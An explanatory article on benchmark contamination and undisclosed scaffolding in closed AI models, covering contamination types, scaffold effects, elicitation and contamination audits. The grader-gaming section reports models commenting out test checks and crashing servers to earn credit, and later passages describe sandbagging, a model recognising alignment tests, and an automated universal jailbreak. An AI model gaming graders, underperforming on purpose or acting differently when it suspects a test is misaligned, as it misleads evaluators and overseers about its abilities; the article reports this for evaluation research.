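# Benchmark contamination and hidden scaffolding in closed AI models

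## What a benchmark score for a closed model is made of

Benchmark contamination occurs when an AI system gets information about a test's answers other than by using the ability being tested. Hidden scaffolding is software that a company runs around a model to improve its performance but doesn't disclose when it reports the model's score. Either can make a model look stronger than it is, and outsiders have difficulty checking for them when the company keeps the model private, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with their strongest models.

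A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or faults in real software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that marks it a grader. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives the system a problem report from a public Python project and then runs the project's own tests. An attempt succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed.

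The systems that take these tests have at their core a large language model, which produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, then draws a token according to them. The numbers that determine those probabilities are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, first on an enormous body of text and later on example answers and graded exercises, and then they stay fixed. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A closed model's weights stay private, so outsiders can use it only through the company's app or its API, a connection that lets one program send text to another and get text back. A tester can see the question and the answer, but little of what happened in between.

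### What the company adds to the weights

The scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call the harness, is the software around the model's weights. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), it covers the instructions placed before the user's text, the tools the model can call, the way their output returns to the model, and the trimming of conversations that grow too long. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines a scaffold *h* as three procedures: one selects what the model sees, another carries out its actions and updates the state of the task, and the last decides when to stop. An agent is then the pair (*m*, *h*) of model and scaffold, and the grader scores what the pair did. A tester who brings a scaffold to an API knows that scaffold well, but the company may have placed another one underneath it.

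The simplest addition is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's input. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the prompt for the company's Claude apps, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish, and updates to the app prompts do not apply to the API. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that the published text for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the date, the model's knowledge cutoff, rules on copyright, and advice to keep answers short. When Willison asked about a feature missing from that text, the model described further blocks on memory, web search and file creation that the app adds when features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one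 fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

API calls can carry such text too. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API and got the correct date back, which the model could not have learned in training that ended months earlier. When a system prompt asking for French was added, the model gave the same date in French, so the added prompt had not replaced the hidden one. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the injected date conflicts with dates written into test questions, and that some models handle the conflict while others get confused.

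Retrieval and tools go further, because they add information and computing power that the weights lack. Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and pasting the relevant passages into the model's input. A tool is a program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, that the model invokes by writing a request in a set format; the scaffold runs the program and returns the result. For example, a model whose weights were fixed last year can easily find last week's election result with a search tool, though the weights don't contain it.

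A company can also send different requests to different models, which engineers call routing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a menu in which GPT-6 Sol answers at the thinking levels from Instant to Extra High, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, answers at the Pro level. Subscribers to the most expensive plan who use up their weekly Pro allowance are automatically switched to GPT-5.6. Safety systems also route requests. When an automatic filter flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. This kind of routing would tend to lower a score, and Anthropic discloses it. When the API falls back to another model on Anthropic's servers, the response includes the name of the model that answered. Even so, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, recorded switches from Fable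 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, which evaluators had to search the logs for to learn which model had done which task.

Two further additions use more computing power to produce the answer. Current models write out long intermediate working before they reply, and the user may see only part of it. Willison notes that OpenAI's API shows developers a summary. The system can also generate several answers and return one of them. Anthropic explains the usual measure, pass@k, as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the rest, five attempts give 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. That figure assumes a grader that recognises the right answer among the five. A product has no answer key and must choose by some other means, such as a majority vote or a trial run of the code, so it gains less. If the company's servers generate the answers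 and choose between them, a tester will see one answer to one question and record a single attempt.

The deployed system is all of this together, including the weights. The biomedical safety benchmark *BioDisclose* (2026) treats the commercial APIs it tests as complete deployments that may include provider instructions, request classifiers and response filters. It also warns that setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in choosing tokens, does not guarantee the same answer twice, because the provider may change the routing or the model version behind the name.

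### Two meanings of "base model"

People often call a model without its additions a "base model", but the phrase has two meanings. In its older technical sense, it means the pretrained network, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. In the looser sense, it means any finished model that someone builds an agent on, or a commercial product with its tools switched off. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the looser sense when it calls gpt-oss-120b its base model, since OpenAI had already trained that model to follow instructions and reason at length.

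A network that has only been pretrained may fail an exam because it continues the list of questions instead of answering them, and companies seldom offer one for testing. A product with its tools off may still carry a hidden prompt. The term *underlying weights* avoids both problems by referring to the trained parameters at the end of all training, run with no tools, retrieval or added instructions. Only the company can run a closed model in exactly that condition, so outsiders approximate it by calling the API with every optional feature disabled.

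### Five types of contamination

With the additions removed, the weights still hold what they absorbed in training, which may include the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts a score as contaminated when the system has picked up clues to the answer in a way that bypasses the ability the test is meant to measure. It classifies contamination by whether the information arrives during training or during the test and, if during training, by what the information is about.

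| Type | What reaches the system | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | Training text includes web pages with a public benchmark's questions and answers | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | A private genetics test draws on published case reports that are also in the training text | Control the sources, or require several to be combined |
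| Temporal | The later outcome | A system "predicts" a disease gene whose discovery came before its training ended | Ask about matters still unresolved at that date |
| Distributional | The pattern that many items share | A model solves new word problems from a familiar template and fails when names or numbers change | Vary the items in ways that leave the skill intact |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent searches the web and finds the benchmark with its answers | Cut network access and review the logs |

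Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Derivative contamination can still occur without a leak, for example when the case reports behind a private genetics exam are on the open web. The distinction depends on whether holding the benchmark out would have prevented the exposure, so a translated or paraphrased question counts as direct, even though a search for matching strings of words would miss it.

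Acquired contamination differs from the other types because it belongs to a single run of the test. The same model may be clean on a benchmark with the network off and contaminated with it on. Angulo and colleagues classify it by where the answer was: inside the test environment (a software project's version history, for example, may contain the fix the task asks for), on the open web, or behind an isolation barrier that the system broke through. The web case is search-time contamination, which can arrive through a search tool that is a legitimate part of the product.

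Whether earlier access to information counts as contamination depends on the ability the test is meant to measure. Learning the medical literature is legitimate preparation for a benchmark of medical knowledge, but it gives away the answers if the benchmark is meant to test diagnosis from unfamiliar evidence. Distributional contamination is the hardest type to identify because practice on similar problems is also how people learn. Angulo and colleagues ask testers to choose in advance changes that should not matter, such as new names and numbers, and to report the score with and without them. They treat a large drop as evidence, but not proof, that the model relied on the template.

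Some developers draw the line more tightly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines contamination as tasks, answers or close variants that appear in training data or that the system can discover during the test, which leaves out the derivative and temporal types. The wider scheme is more useful for a closed model because it lists routes that a company could truthfully omit when it says that it removed the test items from its training data. It is also new. Two outside coders who applied it to published evaluation reports agreed poorly on when the acquired type was relevant, and they found the derivative, temporal and distributional types addressed so rarely that their agreement there was mostly agreement on absence. (The same paper offers a form on which testers can report all five.)

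### Grader gaming

A system can also get credit by exploiting how the grader works, without learning anything about the answer. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They searched for cheating in past test records at their employer, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the US standards agency NIST. Some models had commented out the checks inside a program so that its tests would pass. In a cybersecurity benchmark, models that were supposed to exploit a particular flaw instead crashed the target server with generic denial-of-service attacks, and the grader counted the crash as a success. At least 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark contained such a success.

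Contamination gives the system information about the answer, while grader gaming changes how its answer is scored. The two problems therefore need different fixes. Isolating the test does not fix a grader that accepts crashes, and a better grader cannot detect that a correct answer was copied from the web. Neither diagnosis requires showing that the model meant to cheat, because the validity of a score depends on the evaluator's intent, as NIST explains. The effect on a score can be large. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes that reviewers had traced to reward hacking, a broader term for earning credit through unintended shortcuts.

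### Dividing up a score

Suppose a model's underlying weights would solve 60% of a benchmark's items if none had appeared in its training data. If one item in ten did appear, and the model solves 95% of those, its score is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%.

Suppose the company now adds an undisclosed tool, such as a program that checks each answer and asks for another when the check fails. The tool corrects a quarter of the failures on unseen items. The weights alone fail 40 of every hundred such items, so the tool corrects 10 and the success rate rises from 60% to 70%. The published score becomes 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 95% = 72.5%.

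Exposure and the tool have together added 12.5 points, but how much each of them added depends on which one is counted first.

| Order of counting | Credit to exposure | Credit to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure first | 3.5 (60 to 63.5) | 9.0 (63.5 to 72.5) |
| Tool first | 2.5 (70 to 72.5) | 10.0 (60 to 70) |

The gains from exposure and from the tool overlap, because the tool would have fixed some of the items the model had seen in training. Whichever cause is counted first gets the credit for those items. The overlap is the share of exposed items times the failure rate of the weights times the repair rate, or 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25, which is one point. Averaging the two orders would give exposure 3 points and the tool 9.5, but this split is a convention that no experiment could confirm.

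The same difficulty arises between models and scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, divide the variation in agents' scores into the effects of the model, the scaffold and the interaction between them. They argue that a scaffold that makes the model check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one, so a scaffold does not add a fixed number of points to every model's score. They also argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) casts doubt on this claim, at least for coding, because swapping scaffolds barely changed accuracy in its tests.

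The tool in this example is legitimate. People buy AI systems to get work done, and a system that checks its answers gets more done. Testers also have good reason to want strong scaffolds. Elicitation means drawing out a system's best performance, and OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, because a test that withholds tools a capable user would have can miss an ability altogether. In return, OpenAI asks in its playbook that the report describe the scaffold, the tools and the computing budget. The problem arises when readers see 72.5% beside the model's name in a table and credit the score to the strength of the weights alone.

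The right figure depends on who is asking. A customer who will use the product on new problems, tool included, should expect 70%, so the published score is 2.5 points too high. A researcher who wants to know how far the weights themselves have improved since last year needs the 60% figure. Rerunning the benchmark with the tool off would give 63.5% instead, because the weights contain memorised answers.

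## Four views of what the score should measure

Evaluators disagree about what a benchmark should report. Some want the score to describe the model alone, while others want it to describe the strongest system that anyone could build on it. Some researchers distrust the scores and try instead to recover a reliable ranking of the models. Others hold that nobody can interpret a score until its publisher discloses the setup used to produce it.

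### Isolating the model

Builders of standardised leaderboards want score differences to reflect differences between models. They run every model in the same scaffold, and many write new questions or keep the questions secret. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), a newsletter post that gives its writers' own views, explains why scores from different sources are hard to compare. Even for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that is one of the simpler benchmarks to run, four programs word the instructions differently and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, the model's average score moved between 74% and 80%, a range that chance could explain with so few questions. Agents' scores are more sensitive to the benchmark's setup, and the scaffold affects them more than any other part of it.

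Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, such as mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. An evaluator who customises the scaffold for each model risks hill-climbing, which means adjusting the setup until the score on that particular test goes up.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, takes this view further. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts the system in small interactive games whose rules it must work out by playing. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the official leaderboard should help the public judge how close AI models are to human-level general intelligence. A designer who has studied the games can raise the score by writing advice into a scaffold, or just by choosing the right tools for it, without making the model better at anything else. The leaderboard would then measure the designer's intelligence along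 with the model's.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6, running in a hand-crafted scaffold, scored 97.1% in a known game and 0% in an unfamiliar one. Two games are a small sample, but the gap is very large. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argues that a truly general intelligence shouldn't need task-specific guidance from people, since ordinary people play these games without any.

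The same reasoning applies to exposure to the tasks. ARC Prize verifies scores only on a hidden test set, so a model has to reason about new tasks instead of recalling old ones. Its official leaderboard never lists scores on the public games, because those games are easier than the private ones and designers may have practised on them.

These rules are harder to apply to closed models. ARC Prize decided to give the models no tools, but conceded that they might be using their own behind the API, which it called a black box. If one company's service searches the web or checks its answers and another's does not, the resulting difference in scores will look like a difference between the models, even when both are tested in identical scaffolds.

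ARC Prize also banned scaffolds at first, but has since relaxed the ban. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless software puts it back into the input, so a long game requires some program to select what carries over. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now gives results under two scaffolds. One carries forward notes that the model selects, and the other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. Both are general-purpose forms of memory, so ARC Prize still excludes human knowledge of the games, which it had objected to most.

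*SWE-Bench Pro V2* makes a different compromise. It cuts off network access so that agents can't look up the answers, but it runs most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own coding scaffolds. It therefore reports each result for a "system", meaning a model, its effort setting and its scaffold together. The paper acknowledges that blocking the network doesn't rule out contamination, because the public projects and their fixes are older than the models and may have been in the training data.

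### Testing the strongest system

A standard scaffold is a poor way to test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. An attacker will use whatever tools work best, so testing without them may make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI builds its playbook for outside evaluators around this problem. The playbook separates three kinds of claim that a test can support, each requiring a different scaffold.

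| Claim | Scaffold required | Result of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do tasks of a certain type | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The test misses an ability that the system has |
| Comparison: one system outperforms another under shared conditions | One shared scaffold, or a fixed set of standard scaffolds chosen in advance | A difference in setup passes for a difference between systems |
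| Safeguards: the protections withstand a certain kind of attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question | The protections look stronger than they are |

The argument for strong elicitation starts from the fact that one success shows a system can do a task, whereas a failure may only reflect a limitation of the scaffold. On long tasks, for example, the record of earlier work can exceed the amount of text a model can take in. Some scaffolds use compaction, which condenses the record while keeping what matters for the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skills, when the scaffold used compaction. A tester who didn't use it would have recorded a lower score and might have attributed that score to the model's limits.

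The computing budget has a similar effect. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on its cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report such scores as lower bounds. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $20, the success rate is only 2%, but a success costs $1,000 on average, which many attackers could afford.

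A model can also score low because it refuses the task or deliberately underperforms, the latter being known as sandbagging. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might lead its developers to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act if it didn't suspect a test.

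Testing safeguards requires the same effort from the attacker. Experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its protections for many harmful requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, to build a scaffold that reapplied the pattern at every turn. A tester who only typed requests by hand could have missed how serious the attack would become once automated. But OpenAI also warns that a test with a far larger budget than any real attacker has will exaggerate the danger.

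This approach leaves evaluators free to make choices that inflate a score. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed agents' results under different scaffolds, recommend running a model in several scaffolds and taking the best result to find its maximum capability. But the best result is partly luck. If five equally good scaffolds each give a model a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and the highest will average about 66%. Evaluators can remove this inflation by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. This would also reveal scaffolds that suit only the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that the specialised scaffolds in their data may be of this kind.

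OpenAI has a commercial interest in the matter too. It asks evaluators of its models to include at least one run in Codex, arguing that users are likely to rely on it. This is a sensible minimum for a capability test, but it also makes the company's own product part of the measurement. OpenAI doesn't always benefit from high scores, which help to sell a coding model but can delay the release of a model that is good at hacking.

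### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that leaderboard builders' efforts to keep exposure out of the test are hopeless for one common kind of exposure. They accept that training on the test data, meaning the actual questions and answers, is wrong, but they distinguish it from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what benchmarks require when preparing the model. For instance, a developer might mix question-and-answer exercises into the pretraining text. A developer can also train on the test task indirectly, by trying several mixtures of training text and keeping the one that gives the best benchmark scores.

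Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this as malpractice, since practice is a reasonable way to make models better at answering questions. But developers give their models different amounts of practice, so a model can lead a benchmark because it has had more. Angulo and colleagues would class much of this advantage as distributional contamination, and they propose varying the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can reliably detect, forbid or discourage the practice, so they propose giving models more of it.

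"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" draws an analogy with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up. The paper similarly proposes fine-tuning every language model on the same task-relevant examples before the test, which means giving it a further, shorter round of training that adjusts its weights. This should help models that have not practised the task much more than those that have, making the comparison fairer. In the paper's experiments, the lead of newer models over older ones disappeared after this step.

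The proposal rests on the view that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, which Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The evidence comes from image recognition, where accuracy figures changed from one dataset to the next but the order of the models mostly held. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, designed to match the standard ImageNet collection only in size. When they trained the leading model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs finished in the same order. Every design in that experiment learned from the same images, but language models come already trained on data that the evaluator neither knows nor controls, so a weaker model can rank higher because it had more preparation for the test. Hardt asks whether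 we would prefer the worse student who prepared more or the better student who prepared less.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) use "model potential" for what a benchmark measures once models have been equally prepared. They report that after equal preparation, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from about 76%. This agreement supports their view but doesn't prove it, because equal training could also erase real differences. For example, a company that has spent heavily on teaching its model to write code would say that it is selling that skill.

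"The same preparation" is also hard to define. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning exercises. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. Some benchmarks have no training set. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has one, but it consists largely of reading-comprehension exercises.

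Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one solved example. They first train the model on that example, rewarding the right answer. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding each answer that matches the majority of the model's own attempts. The choice of example changed the score by less than 1%. Scores were nearly as high on questions left out of training, so the models had not merely fitted the training questions.

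Both methods change the weights, so testers cannot use them on most closed models. Even when a company sells fine-tuning as a service, it controls the procedure, and a tester cannot confirm that two companies fine-tuned their models in the same way. The models in the train-before-test study were all open, and the largest had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest systems have.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, question whether the rankings need correcting. They compared the results of 47 publicly released models on four benchmarks, in the original wording and in paraphrase. A model that had memorised a question should do worse when the words change. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means the same order, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that exposure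 to the test questions had raised the models' scores by similar amounts. Their method can detect uneven exposure. A model that they knew had trained on the test questions of a mathematics benchmark fell 17 places on that benchmark.

This finding fits the case for equal preparation, because paraphrasing detects memorised wording but doesn't change the type of task. A model with long practice at multiple-choice questions will do well on both versions. These models may therefore have memorised about equally but had unequal practice. The 47 models also differed widely in strength, and a correlation across a wide range can stay high even when models with similar scores, such as the strongest closed models, change rank.

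### Requiring disclosure first

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that an agent's score on long tasks is not valid for comparing models unless the score's publisher discloses the scaffold. Their premise is that the model depends on the scaffold, which selects everything the model sees. The model's input includes earlier steps only if the scaffold supplies them again, and errors only if the scaffold reports them.

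Zhang and colleagues describe this in terms of control engineering, where a controller observes a process and corrects it as it runs. The scaffold is the controller, and the model proposes the next action. Three properties belong to the scaffold. Stability means that, on average, the work moves towards the goal or at least not away from it. Context drift is how fast relevant information drops out of the model's input, and control lag is the number of steps between detecting an error and getting a correction to the model. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but its recovery from them depends on the scaffold. If a program crashes and the scaffold cuts off the error message, even an excellent model may carry on as though the program had worked.

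People read a published score as a fact about the model, as a sign of progress in the field, or as a fact about the whole agent. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the last reading is well defined without further information. For comparing models, they accept either running every model in one disclosed scaffold or running several models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to the score.

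They also answer some likely objections. One is that better models will soon manage their own memory and recover from their own errors. They reply that as models improved, the developers of Claude Code redesigned parts of their scaffold but did not remove them. Another is that a single standard scaffold would be enough. They accept this as a valid method, but say that any scaffold will suit some models better than others, so readers still need to know which one the tester used. A third is that scaffolds make too little difference to change how models rank. They cite their own experiment, in which changing the scaffold often reversed the order. However, the models were only a few points apart, so chance could account for some of the reversals.

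The most fundamental objection is that customers buy the model and scaffold together, so separating them is artificial. Zhang and colleagues agree where customers are concerned. But a table that ranks models by name is a narrower claim, and supporting it requires separating the model from its scaffold. They limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar strength, since a much stronger model will win in almost any scaffold. They also concede that disclosure may not stop someone from picking the scaffold that gives a favoured model the best results.

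Published scores often fall short of this standard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the setups behind published results from developers and researchers. For the airline part of TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, the setup for Claude 3.7 Sonnet added instructions on how to use a planning tool. For DeepSeek R1, the entry is "None specified". OpenAI's o4-mini appears twice, once without custom tools or prompts and once with an optimised version of the program that plays the customer. Comparing these scores would mean comparing results from four different setups.

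Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, make the parallel argument about training data. Readers need to know how much of a test was in the training data, and outsiders cannot measure that directly without access to the data. Most models had no public figures on this overlap. Both demands apply to a closed model, because the company holds both the training data and the software behind the API. Readers have to trust what the company discloses unless someone can check it.

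### Where the views are compatible

Different tests can rank the same two models differently without contradicting each other. Suppose model A passes 62% of a benchmark in a simple shared scaffold and 70% in its maker's own scaffold, while model B passes 58% in the shared scaffold and 76% in its maker's. A researcher comparing the models under equal conditions will put A first, and a safety team looking for the most dangerous system will start with B. If equal fine-tuning then brings both to 74%, this test gives a hospital that plans to train one of them on its own records no reason to prefer either.

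Most holders of these views accept that the right test depends on what it is meant to measure. OpenAI approves of fixed setups for comparison, such as the one METR uses to estimate the length of tasks a system can complete. METR uses the same tasks, scoring rules and small set of scaffolds for all the models in a batch, and it retested the models when it changed its tasks and software. Epoch AI prefers a standard scaffold for comparing models but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what frontier systems can do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scaffold builders' results separately, and most of these are self-reported. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt keep ordinary testing for judging a model as delivered, and Gundlach and colleagues would use the customer's actual scaffold to predict performance in typical use.

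The views still conflict over models' exposure to tests. ARC Prize tries to prevent it by keeping tests hidden, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues expect developers to prepare for any type of task that becomes important. A hidden test can keep its questions secret, but developers who know the format can still practise it. Giving every model the same preparation before testing would correct for that practice, but testers generally cannot do this with closed models.

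Hidden augmentation spoils a comparison of models, but it matters less to a customer if the company tested the system it sells. A safety team has more reason to worry, because the reported score will be too low if the company later deploys a stronger configuration than the one it tested, or if a thief takes the weights and builds a better scaffold around them.

### What the disagreement turns on

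Five factual questions decide how much weight each view deserves for closed models.

- **Exposure:** How far does earlier contact with a test raise scores, and does it raise some companies' scores more than others', which would distort the rankings as well as the figures?
- **Scaffolds:** How much do scaffolds change the scores of comparable models, given that Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of at most 8 points for the same model in three scaffolds, while Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did?
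- **Concealment:** Do companies in fact put undisclosed tools, prompts or extra attempts behind their APIs, or is a plain API call close to a test of the underlying weights?
- **Detection:** Can outsiders discover contamination or hidden augmentation from a system's answers alone?
- **Trust:** When a company does disclose its training data and setup, can anyone confirm that the disclosure is complete and describes the system that took the test?

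## How much training on test material raises scores

Training on a test's questions may add nothing to a model's score, or it may account for much of it. Outsiders can rarely search a closed model's training data, so researchers have checked what test material models can reproduce, deliberately trained smaller models on test questions, and written new versions of old tests to see whether scores fall.

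### How test items reach the training data

Pretraining text comes largely from web crawls, which collect whatever is public. Researchers usually publish a benchmark's questions and answers so that others can use them, and people copy them into code repositories, papers and forum posts. Some test material was public before the benchmark using it existed, including the bug reports, fixes and release notes behind SWE-bench.

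Developers try to remove test items before training, mostly by searching for shared strings. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues tested several published filters on pairs of test and training items that had the same content in different words. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the pairs from CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 0.6% from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

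Test material can also enter a model's training set through synthetic data. Developers now have models write training text in bulk, including reworded versions of existing exercises, and a model that has learned a test's content can reproduce it in that text.

Test items can also enter the training data for later stages, when the model is trained on graded exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model with public training data. They found at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, word for word in the exercises for one of these stages. Although the Olmo team had filtered its data, it missed these questions and was reporting ZebraLogic scores. The team has since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the data were public.

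Grading rules may leak along with answers. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a task from the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. The task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but set no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model included the four ranges that the hidden tests check. According to an automatic judge, it stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks from the same benchmark, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A trained musician could guess conventional vocal ranges, so the harmony example is weak evidence on its own. But Qin and colleagues also cite an audit by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after the auditors edited the task to contradict it.

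### Why exposure helps without word-for-word recall

Each time a passage appears in training, training adjusts the model's weights to make the passage's wording more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can reproduce the passage word for word. With fewer repetitions, the wording becomes somewhat more likely, which may be enough for the model to choose the right option or produce the right name.

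In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how many copies of a test a model must train on before it can recite the answers. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the maximum. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought scores back to about zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics from them.

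But even one copy made the solutions more predictable to the models than any amount of clean training would have, according to the curve the researchers fitted to their results. A model can therefore show signs of exposure without scoring any higher. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can stop a model from reciting the rest of a memorised solution.

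The largest of these models had 344 million weights and could solve almost no MATH problems on its own, so it could score only by reciting answers. A strong model can gain more from less exposure because it can solve most of a problem itself and may need only one missing detail.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found such details when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a coding test built from Python bug reports. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes signs of contamination that OpenAI first saw in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.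 Django added it in 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes.

To test other companies' models as well, OpenAI used GPT-5 as an interrogator. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the tests and the gold patch, which is the human-written fix used as the reference answer. It then had 15 turns to draw out details of the task from a target model. GPT-5 could change the target's instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's reply, adapting its strategy to earlier answers. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI reviewed the published examples by hand.

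The targets were GPT-5.2's chat version, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI published an example from each.

| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's identifier and a fragment of its description | The exact fix, including a new condition that checks both the username and the password |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task's identifier and its general subject | The file, the method, the four lines that the fix changed and the programmer's comment above them, word for word |
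| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's identifier | Details of the description, the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change |

The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest of the three. The fragment specified that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could guess much of the fix from that, though probably not the password check. The other two are hard to explain without exposure, since a model couldn't work out a programmer's comment or a line number from a general description. But they prove exposure only for particular tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, or how much lower the scores would have been without exposure.

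### How a flawed test rewards exposure

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any problems they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that weren't in the task description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

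A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has a flaw of the first kind. The description asks for a diagram tool to read type annotations. The original programmer happened to name a helper function `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A solution that uses a different name fails with an import error before any test runs. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has a flaw of the second kind. The original fix dealt with three reported problems, and the tests cover all three, but the description contains only one.

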